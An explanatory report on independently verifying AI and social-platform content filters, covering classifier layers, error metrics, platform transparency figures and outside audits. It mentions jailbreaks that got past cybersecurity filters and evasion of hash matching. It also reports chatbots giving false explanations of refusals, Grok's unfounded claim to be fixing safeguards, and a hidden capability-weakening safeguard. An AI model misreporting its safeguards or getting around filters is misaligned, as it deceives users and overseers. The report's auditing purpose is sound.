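# Verifying that a deployed AI content filter works independently of its own reports

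## What a content filter is and what there is to verify

A content filter is an automated component that checks material entering or leaving an online service and blocks it, flags it or lets it pass. Social platforms run filters on users' posts, pictures and videos. Generative AI companies run them on the requests people send to a chatbot and on its answers. The filters are meant to stop material ranging from nudity and hate speech to child sexual abuse imagery, encouragement of self-harm and instructions for making weapons.

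The company that runs the filter (the provider) usually also supplies the evidence that it works. The provider writes the rules, chooses the sample, labels it and publishes the result. In outside verification, someone who does not answer to the provider, such as a researcher, journalist, auditor or public body, gathers evidence that would look different if the filter were failing, whatever the provider reports. The verifier needs to know which component is being tested and what "works" means, neither of which is obvious.

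### A message through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a particular virus. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort material into categories, checks the question. If it doesn't flag the question, the main model either answers or refuses, since developers also train it to refuse some requests. Another classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. The provider also monitors accounts over time and may restrict or close one whose requests form a worrying pattern.

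OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes one such arrangement in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that classifies the answer by threat type and blocks it if the type is high-risk. For the two more capable models in the family, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal numerical states instead of its words. When those states look suspicious, the service pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks the answer. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a similar design in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer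 together. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they only lead to a check by the second classifier.

An outside tester sees only whether a reply comes back, which makes it hard to tell which part of the system was responsible. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots for Canadian policymakers. They distinguish the trained model, the developer system that other software reaches through an API (a programming interface), and the consumer app. Each can act on both the prompt and the reply, and all of these controls are optional. Their attacks drew harmful content from ChatGPT in 62% of runs through the API and 38% through the app. They could not tell whether the app's extra filters or a difference in models explained the gap, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes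 a stronger one.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws a related distinction between the model, which is the trained network, and the system, which is that network plus an interface, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. The paper defines black-box access as access that lets a tester only send queries and observe outputs. A black-box test measures the system, so it can show that a dangerous question went unanswered but not what prevented the answer.

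Sometimes users cannot even tell that a filter has acted. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company's safety document described this intervention as "not visible to the user", whereas the restrictions on biology and cybersecurity came with a notice. A user who received a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had weakened it. After researchers protested, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model and that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

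Even when a filter displays a notice, a tester can mistake the cause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and files, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. The result can also depend on the user's account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was trained to be able to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. Two testers may therefore send the same sentence to the same model and get different results.

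### A post through a social platform

On a social platform, the simplest check compares an upload with material that reviewers have already judged. Software converts the image or video into a hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for a match in a database. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* traces the method through PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to detect child sexual abuse material, and a shared database of terrorist content that four large companies announced in 2016. Matching works well on copies, but people evade it by altering them. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, mentions added borders, random noise and small changes of pitch.

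New material has no fingerprint on file, so the platform has to predict. Meta (2022), which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a model that estimates whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that uses the estimate to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to a human reviewer, or leave it alone. An outsider who checks only whether a post is still online will record a demotion as a miss.

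Human review does not make it easier for outsiders to tell how a decision was made. Meta says that its technology also handles user reports and acts, or declines to act, by itself where it can analyse the content, so a reported post may be removed without a person having looked at it. The share of decisions made by people is also changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people would still write policy, evaluate the systems and decide matters such as the final appeal against a disabled account.

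### Counting the errors

Whatever layers it uses, a filter can miss content that breaks the rules or block content that doesn't. A hypothetical service might handle 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 break its rules.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message breaks the rules | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Message is acceptable | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

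If 1,000 of 100,000 messages break the rules, a filter might block 800 of them along with 990 acceptable messages. Recall is the share of violating messages that the filter catches, here 80%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the remaining 20%. The over-blocking rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable messages that the filter blocks, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that broke the rules, here 800 of 1,790, or about 45%. Prevalence is the share of all messages that break the rules, here 1%, though platforms often count it in views instead of items.

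More than half of this filter's blocks are mistakes, even though its over-blocking rate is only 1%, because acceptable messages outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1. Precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the over-blocking rate and *p* is prevalence. A change in traffic alone can therefore change precision. If prevalence rose to 10% and the filter stayed the same, precision would rise from 45% to 90%.

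Published rates need the same care about numerators and denominators. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports an earlier finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. Both figures measure over-blocking, the first as a share of actions taken and the second as a share of everything posted, so a reader can't calculate the miss rate from either.

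Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which the filter blocks. Suppose the results in the table were measured at a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.3, the filter might catch 950 of the 1,000 violating messages and wrongly block 4,950 acceptable ones. The miss rate would fall to 5%, the over-blocking rate would rise to 5%, and precision would drop to 16%. At 0.8, it might catch only 500 and wrongly block 99, for a miss rate of 50% and an over-blocking rate of 0.1%. Any provider can bring its miss rate to zero by blocking everything, so a miss rate means little unless someone also measured the over-blocking rate at the same threshold.

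Anthropic made this choice openly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting many false alarms because it judged that a miss could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model as a result. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time. But a laxer filter would also block less, so the miss rates before and after the change are needed to tell whether the classifier became more accurate or only more permissive. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content.

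The measures also depend on which part of the chain is tested. On a difficult test set that OpenAI assembled, its monitoring for GPT-5.6 reached a recall of 87.7% on biology prompts, 89.7% on generated answers and 94.8% overall, which is consistent with each check catching some of what the other misses. In the same document, OpenAI reports results from disallowed-content benchmarks that it ran with the system-level safeguards switched off, so those results measure only the trained model and not the filter around it.

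### Deciding what should have been blocked

Every count in the table depends on someone first sorting the messages into violating and acceptable. A miss is undefined without a rule for that sorting, and people disagree about the rule for reasons that more careful labelling won't remove.

The correct decision on a piece of content can depend on its context. The TSPA guide gives the example of footage that a human rights group uses to document war crimes and a terrorist organisation uses as propaganda. The files may be identical, but the correct treatment differs. The same problem arises with text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. They treat hate speech as a contested concept that varies with the community and the speaker. A slur that members of a group have reclaimed, or a post that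 quotes an insult in order to answer it, can look just like an attack. By their labels, the services over-blocked both kinds of speech and missed hatred phrased without slurs. Someone with a narrower definition of hate speech would count different errors in the same outputs.

In biology the disagreement is about risk. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a question about growing it may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic deliberately blocks such dual-use requests and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very likely benign. A researcher whose question is blocked in either case will call the block an error. Anthropic considers it correct if the request is dual-use. If the request falls within the safety margin, Anthropic concedes that the block is a false positive but keeps it.

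Even with an agreed rule, labellers make mistakes. Meta says it may have two people review a sample when it measures precision, and a third break any tie. Changes in how labellers work can also change the published numbers. Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025, as quoted by The Post Millennial, attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of nudity, violent content and bullying largely to new reviewer training and workflows.

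An outside tester therefore has to say whose rule the test applies. Testing against the provider's own published policy shows whether the provider follows it. Steel and colleagues instead took their categories from a Canadian bill, to test whether the product would meet a public standard. A filter can pass one test and fail the other, and a provider accused of failing can often reply that the tester used the wrong rule.

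### Five claims inside "the filter works"

The weakest claim about a filter is that it exists. A blocked message is some evidence, though the refusal may have come from the model's own training. A notice or an error code from the service is better evidence, and an auditor's inspection of the software is better still. Seeing no sign of a filter is little evidence that there isn't one. For example, Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and the public learned of it from the company's own document.

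A filter may exist but not run on the traffic in question. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, the update went first to its own apps and developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. A tester can check coverage by sending planted test items (material whose correct treatment is known in advance) through the same channel that users have. Records that link a run of the filter to particular messages can also help show coverage, if nobody can alter them unnoticed.

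The claim that a filter catches a stated share of violating material is statistical, and only a count over many labelled items can support it. A single harmful answer given to a journalist disproves the claim that a filter stops everything, but it is not enough to estimate how often the filter fails.

Ordinary test items also reveal little about how well a filter stops people who keep changing their approach until something gets through. OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in its fixed test set. Yet in every round of testing that OpenAI reported at launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are methods that get past the filter across many forbidden requests. It often developed them within hours. The relevant evidence comes from skilled attackers with time to adapt. Even if they fail, the filter may still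 have holes that they did not find in the time they had.

Last, the filter may have changed since it was tested. Providers retrain classifiers, adjust thresholds and replace the underlying model, often without changing the product's name. Repeating the same tests at intervals can reveal changes in behaviour, and externally verifiable version records can reveal changes in the software.

Providers offer their own evidence on all five claims, in three kinds of self-report. Published figures are the counts and rates in transparency reports and system cards, such as the prevalence and "content actioned" numbers in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Records and dashboards are logs of individual decisions, and summaries of them, that a provider shows to a customer, an auditor or a regulator. The chatbot's statements are its replies when someone asks whether a filter is active or why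 it refused. These replies are weak evidence because the model may have no information about the separate classifiers around it.

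## What the provider's own figures measure and leave out

Most large platforms publish how many items they removed, what share of those they found before a user complained, and how often people saw material that broke the rules. Some also publish test scores for their classifiers. Most of these figures leave out the total amount of violating material, which a reader needs to calculate a miss rate.

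### Items removed

Meta's "content actioned" figure counts the items the company acted on for violating its rules. The count comes from Meta's own logs, and Meta's own decisions determine which items count as violating. For example, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021) gives 13.6 million pieces of content removed from Facebook for violence and incitement. That could be nearly all such content or a small fraction of it.

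The number of posts removed goes up when users post more violating material, but also when the platform widens its rules or wrongly removes more posts. It can fall for equally varied reasons. In 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported a significant drop in posts removed from Facebook for hateful content. The drop alone doesn't show whether there was less hate speech on Facebook or whether Meta was removing less of it.

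Counting errors can also make the published figures wrong. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists several, including a system that did not log certain removals of posts with links if nobody tried to view the post within seven days. In July 2019 the company found that it had been miscounting actions for three quarters, largely because its logs did not correctly count actions taken within a few milliseconds of each other. Meta disclosed these errors itself, and outsiders could hardly have found them from the published totals.

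### The proactive rate

The proactive rate, as defined in Meta's *Proactive rate*, is the amount of content a platform found and acted on before users reported it, divided by all the content it acted on. Neither amount includes violations that nobody found.

Suppose users post 100,000 violating items. The filter finds 4,850 of them, users report another 150, and the platform removes all 5,000. The proactive rate, which is the share of removed items that the filter found, is 4,850 / 5,000, or 97%. But the platform removed only 5% of the violating items, and the other 95,000 stayed up.

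| Filter finds | Users report | Total removed | Proactive rate | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,850 | 150 | 5,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 4,850 | 0 | 4,850 | 100% | 4.85% |
| 4,850 | 5,000 | 9,850 | 49% | 9.85% |
| 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 97% | 100% |

Meta's proactive rate is the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before users reported it. The rate could be 97% whether Meta acted on 5% of all violations or every one. With no change to the filter, the rate also rises if users give up on reporting and falls if they report more, even though more reporting is better for everyone. Meta warns that the metric doesn't reflect violations it failed to detect and that better user reporting may lower it.

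Meta has also changed how it calculates its proactive rate. Until late 2022, it counted an item as proactive if its systems detected it first, even if a user reported it before Meta acted. It now counts such items as reactive, which it says made little difference. In 2023 it stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation.

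### The leaked Facebook estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, including staff estimates of how much violating content the company acted on. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carried the opening of The Wall Street Journal's report on the documents. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of hate speech views on the platform. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5% of hate speech views, and at 0.6% of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

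The public figures for the same year were very different. Facebook reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech and 96.7% for violence and incitement. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told Congress in 2020 that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021). That percentage leaves out any hate speech the company did not find.

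The leaked and published numbers can all be correct, as the first row of the table shows, but they are not directly comparable. The Journal described the hate speech estimates as shares of views that cover only automated removals, whereas the proactive rate counts items and covers every kind of action. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quoted the line "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate" from an internal document, but the line doesn't specify the unit. The leaked figures are also the company's own estimates, and they could still be wrong even though staff did not write them for publication.

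In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, published in October 2021, the company's vice-president of integrity denied that it had misrepresented its progress (Rosen, 2021). He argued that removals were the wrong measure because Facebook automatically deletes a post only when it is confident that the post is hate speech, and otherwise may show it to fewer people or send it for review. He said a lower threshold would delete more posts that describe or condemn hate speech. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked readers to judge the company by prevalence instead.

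He is right that demotion helps, since a post that hardly anyone sees does less harm than one left to spread. But the proactive rate still isn't evidence of how much the filter catches. The Journal also reported that Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made its technology look more successful in the public statistics than it was, as they would in the table's second row.

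Rosen pointed to a planned audit by the accounting firm EY. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes EY's opinion that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects", judged against specified criteria. Such an audit can find faulty logs or arithmetic, but a correctly calculated proactive rate of 97% would pass whether the filter caught 5% of violations or nearly all of them.

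### Prevalence

Meta defines prevalence as the share of content views that were views of violating content. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how staff sample views from Facebook or Instagram and label the content shown in each as violating or not. The company may sample more heavily from parts of the service where violations are more common, to reduce the uncertainty. It publishes a range at 95% confidence, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, but only an upper limit for very rare violations.

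Prevalence is better evidence than the proactive rate because the sample includes content that the filter missed, but it doesn't measure the share of hate speech that the filter misses. If 5 in every 10,000 views show hate speech, the filter may have prevented another 95 such views, or it may have prevented none on a service where people rarely post hate speech. So Facebook's 2021 prevalence of 0.05% for hate speech is compatible with the leaked figure of 3% to 5%.

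Meta attributes recent changes in its figures to at least three causes. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to large language models (LLMs) that closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to "real world events". In late 2025, Instagram's figure for nudity had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in how reviewers label the samples. Only the first of these causes is a change in the filter, and readers have to rely on Meta to tell them which cause applies to each change.

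The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. Prevalence is based on views, so a violating post that nobody sees adds nothing to it, however long the filter leaves the post up.

Labelling errors can badly distort measured prevalence when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year, with an LLM as the labeller. If *p* is the true prevalence, *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate, the measured prevalence is *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If 1,000 of a million views are violating, a labeller that recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable views will count 900 true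 violations and 999 false ones. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true 0.1%.

Anyone who knows the labeller's error rates can reverse the distortion by calculating (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), which gives 0.1% again in this example. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure internally and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

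Pinterest also keeps its enforcement models out of the labelling. Their risk scores make suspicious items more likely to be sampled, and the calculation weights each item to correct for this, but the scores never decide whether an item counts as a violation. If they did, a kind of post that the enforcement model misclassifies could get past the filter and also be left out of the count of what the filter missed. Meta may face a version of this problem, since it announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence while also deploying AI to enforce its rules. If the two systems tend to miss the same violations, prevalence will look too low.

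Outsiders can study Pinterest's method but not its results for sensitive policies, because the company keeps the absolute levels confidential.

### Precision and classifier scores

Meta's *Precision* describes a similar exercise on a sample of content that the company acted on. The sample excludes posts that the filter missed, so the measure gives no information about misses.

A benchmark score can cover both kinds of error. The provider chooses and labels a set of items, runs the classifier on them and compares its output with the labels, so the result depends on which items it chose. A set full of obvious violations will produce high recall, while a deliberately hard one, like the set OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, will produce lower recall. The score also does not show that the same classifier runs on live traffic at the same threshold.

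Since July 2025 the EU has required large platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in a standard template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results from eight platforms. Most of the figures were close to perfect. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube's figures for user content were 0.989, 0.864 and 0.0015, and that recall would mean its automated systems caught about one violation in 670.

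Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, so it can be high when recall is close to zero. If 1% of items break the rules, a filter that blocks nothing is 99% accurate. YouTube's three scores would be consistent if about 1.1% of the items it evaluated broke the rules and its systems missed almost all of them. But YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two recall figures are comparable. YouTube may have counted "all violations" differently in each case. Facebook's 0.52 may not be comparable with the leaked estimates either, because recall depends on how a company estimates the violations it missed.

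### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a "statement of reasons" whenever they restrict a user's content or account. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each record has fields for the rule the content broke, the type of content, the restriction, the dates, and whether automation detected the content or made the decision. The records don't include the content or a link to it, so nobody can use them to check whether a decision was right. The database also has no records of posts that the filter missed.

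Outsiders can compare a platform's entries in the database with the periodic transparency reports that the DSA also requires it to publish. Both are the platform's own accounts of the same activity, so they can agree and still both be wrong, but a discrepancy means that at least one is wrong or that they count different things.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) was the first systematic comparison of platforms' submissions to the database with their own transparency reports. It covered all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024, and used each platform's latest report. Pinterest's figures were the most consistent and X's the least. X's report listed about 2.05 million actions over 54 days, but the company sent the database only 466,400 records in 100 days. According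 to the report, 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts were automated. In the database, X marked every decision as made without automation and on the day the content was created. It also classed 99.8% of the content as "synthetic media", a category meant for material such as AI-generated images.

Other mismatches had plausible innocent explanations. Facebook and Instagram reported removing more than 90% of content automatically, yet neither marked any database records as fully automated. Meta may have chosen "partially automated" because people check samples of the system's decisions, though Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading. Snapchat attributed hundreds of records to "trusted flaggers", a legal status that no organisation yet held, apparently because it had an internal programme of the same name. TikTok's report listed 45% of removals as automated,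 compared with 95% in the database, but the report covered only September 2023, which barely overlapped with the period of the database records. The database's form also contributed to the poor data because it had no option for decisions about accounts, so platforms entered accounts as "other".

In *When Transparency Falls Short* (April 2026), Tessa, Shahi and colleagues used the database to check whether platforms' behaviour changed around the European Parliament election in June 2024. They compared records from before and after the election, using 1.58 billion from the same eight platforms between March and October that year. Several platforms had described special election measures in their own risk assessments, and TikTok said it had created new automated ones. The researchers found small increases in activity on most platforms but no meaningful shift in the volume or speed of moderation.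 They also found no sign that platforms had cleared a backlog of election posts afterwards. The largest spikes they examined included fraudulent adverts on YouTube and fake job offers on LinkedIn.

The platforms may still have acted. Pinterest and LinkedIn already limited political content, and vague records could have hidden a real change on any platform. The researchers repeated the earlier consistency checks on the last 100 days of their data and found that the original concerns about transparency persisted.

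The EU then standardised the transparency reports and adjusted the database to match. In a May 2026 study, Trujillo and colleagues compared the first standardised reports with 630 million database records for the second half of 2025. The table shows how many million actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should be about equal.

| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
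|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (adverts) | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business reported figures close to those they recorded in the database. For user content, YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as it recorded. In other cases, platforms recorded more actions than they reported. Snapchat recorded 1.76 million actions prompted by users' notices of illegal content but reported 2,961.

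X sends the database only decisions about illegal content and none about breaches of its own terms, which partly explains its missing entries. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X handle the two kinds of reporting. For mismatches in general, they list different counting rules, different cut-off dates, separate software and error as possible causes, and conclude that the published data cannot show which applies. The data also cannot show which source is more accurate, or reveal actions that a platform left out of both. The mismatches are good evidence of unreliable reporting, but they are not evidence that any of these filters failed.

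### A chatbot's statements about its own filter

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a button for editing images on X. Users soon used it to undress women and children in photographs. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported the complaints for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and quoted a post by Grok: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The article attributed the statement to the chatbot and quoted nobody from the company.

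A language model wrote the post, which reads like an official statement about an investigation and a repair. Such a model composes replies from patterns in its training and the text it receives as input, so it is likely to answer angry complaints about harmful images with an apology and a promise to fix the problem, whether or not any engineer is working on it. The post could count as evidence only if the model had access to something like an incident report or the filter's logs, and a fluent reply doesn't show that it did.

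The difficulty is greater when the filter is a separate program. If a provider turns off the classifier that checks a chatbot's answers but changes nothing in the model or its input, a user who asks whether the filter is on will get the same range of replies as before. The replies therefore cannot show whether the filter is working. Some providers describe their safeguards in the hidden instructions that a model receives with each conversation. The chatbot may repeat that description accurately, but it is still the provider's claim and may be out of date.

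Grok's post happened to be right that something had gone wrong, but the evidence for that came from elsewhere. Users had complained about the images, and Reuters counted 102 public requests in ten minutes to edit people into bikinis. That count measures attempts and doesn't show how often Grok complied. Only new requests to the live system, like those testers made after X announced a fix, could show whether the promised repair worked.

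## Measuring error rates with labelled test items

An outside tester can measure a filter's miss rate without the provider's figures by sending it test items whose correct treatment the tester already knows. Most of the work is choosing the items and finding out what happened to each one. Much of the published research concerns hate speech, for which large labelled collections are public.

### The procedure

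The tester first writes down the rule in enough detail to settle difficult cases, such as whether users may quote a slur to condemn it. Otherwise the tester could decide those cases after seeing the results.

People independent of the provider then label the items against the rule. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), three annotators for each language or country labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. They practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then labelled 20,000 tweets under written guidelines, and the majority decided each label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, although most tweets were neutral, which makes agreement easier.

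Each harmful item should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject with similar wording. If the harmful item calls for the expulsion of a religious group, its counterpart might be a news report that a politician made that demand. A filter that blocks both is probably reacting to the words they share. The pairs also prevent a filter from scoring well by blocking everything, because it would misclassify every harmless item.

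The test team runs the items through the live filter in a closed setting, such as a private group or a stream with no audience, so that nobody else sees the harmful material.

The tester records every outcome, including error messages and silence. A message that vanished without a notice may have been blocked, but a request that timed out is not evidence about the filter. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a good model for this step. The Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, prepared 14,000 requests to ten language models, of which 476 failed for technical reasons even after retries. It kept these failures separate from refusals and found no significant pattern in them. Software classified the replies, and two people independently checked a sample of 390 without seeing the software's classifications. The Board switched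 off the cloud companies' content filters to study the models' own refusals. A filter tester would leave them on and then have to work out which errors were blocks.

Last, the tester calculates both error rates for each category of item. Suppose a filter mostly checks for slurs, and the tester sends it 200 pairs.

| | Harmful items missed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with slurs | 2 | 90 |
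| 100 pairs without slurs | 94 | 2 |
| All 200 pairs | 96 (48%) | 92 (46%) |

The totals suggest that the filter does little better than chance. The separate rows show that it blocks almost anything with a slur and passes almost anything without one, which is much more useful to someone who has to fix the filter or decide whether to rely on it.

### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers type comments into a chat beside the video. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. After surveying 43 large platforms for one where they could post hateful messages without exposing the public to them, they chose Twitch because streamers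 can adjust AutoMod's filters one by one and AutoMod gives a reason for each message it holds.

The team set up its own streaming accounts and wrote separate programs to post messages in the chat, read the chat as a viewer would, and receive AutoMod's notifications of held messages. Every message should have turned up either in the chat or among the notifications, but some turned up in neither. Most of the missing messages contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect that a site-wide block had removed them before they reached AutoMod. A tester would have credited AutoMod with removing these messages after reading only the chat, or counted them as misses after reading only the notifications.

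Twitch also kept banning the test accounts, even though the programs stayed within its posting limits. The researchers needed at least 30 accounts to send about 300,000 messages in all. The main test used over 107,000 comments from four public datasets, with AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

| Dataset | Contents | Miss rate | Over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 81% | 9% |
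| DynaHate | Sentences that people wrote to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, mostly implicit hate | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts with implicit hate | 94% | 3% |
| Overall | | 78% | 16% |

Implicit hate speech conveys contempt through stereotypes, insinuation or coded language instead of slurs. AutoMod missed nearly all of it. It also missed four-fifths of the SBIC posts that every annotator rated offensive, so disagreement among the annotators can't explain those misses.

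### Changing one feature at a time

These rates don't explain why AutoMod failed. To find out, Shukla and colleagues took 110 SBIC posts that it had missed and checked that none contained a slur. They then replaced the neutral name of each target group with a slur for the same group and sent the posts again. Twitch blocked all 110. Nothing else in the sentences had changed, so the slurs must have caused the blocks, though the site-wide block may have caught some of the messages before AutoMod did.

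The researchers also tested whether AutoMod blocks acceptable messages. They picked 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to use each one in educational or supportive sentences, such as a statement that LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its "some filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Twitch's guidelines allow otherwise forbidden words "in an empowering way" when the intent is clear, so the filter failed to apply an exception in Twitch's own rules. The 89.5% doesn't estimate how much ordinary chat AutoMod blocks, because the researchers chose phrases likely to trigger it.

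A streamer can tell AutoMod to permit particular words, but this would also let people use those words as abuse. Changing the strictness doesn't help much either. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, raising the filtering from "some" to "maximum" increased recall only from 6.31% to 6.42% and made AutoMod block even more of the supportive sentences.

Another experiment kept the messages the same but changed the conversation around them. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages. It blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless messages, and reordering the messages made no difference. AutoMod was apparently judging each message without regard to the rest of the chat.

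Researchers can vary almost any feature in this way. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to text and counted how often four language models changed their verdict on whether it was hateful. The Oversight Board used requests that differed only in the country and the leader or institution they named. Models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and satirical verse about places that permit such criticism, and 34% about places that punish it. Some models said they refused because of a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then criticised leaders elsewhere. Researchers could tell that these explanations were false only by comparing responses across conversations.

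If the filter gives different verdicts on two versions of a test item, that is an error only if the rule requires the same verdict for both. The rule may require different verdicts when the speaker's ethnicity shows that a slur is reclaimed.

### Five commercial moderation services

Many websites send each post to an outside moderation service, which returns scores for categories such as hate or insults, and then decide what to do at each score. Hartmann and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The table gives their results on two of the four datasets. Civil Comments contains long, openly abusive comments, while the hate in SBIC is often implicit.

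| Service | Civil Comments: miss rate | Civil Comments: over-blocking rate | SBIC: miss rate | SBIC: over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

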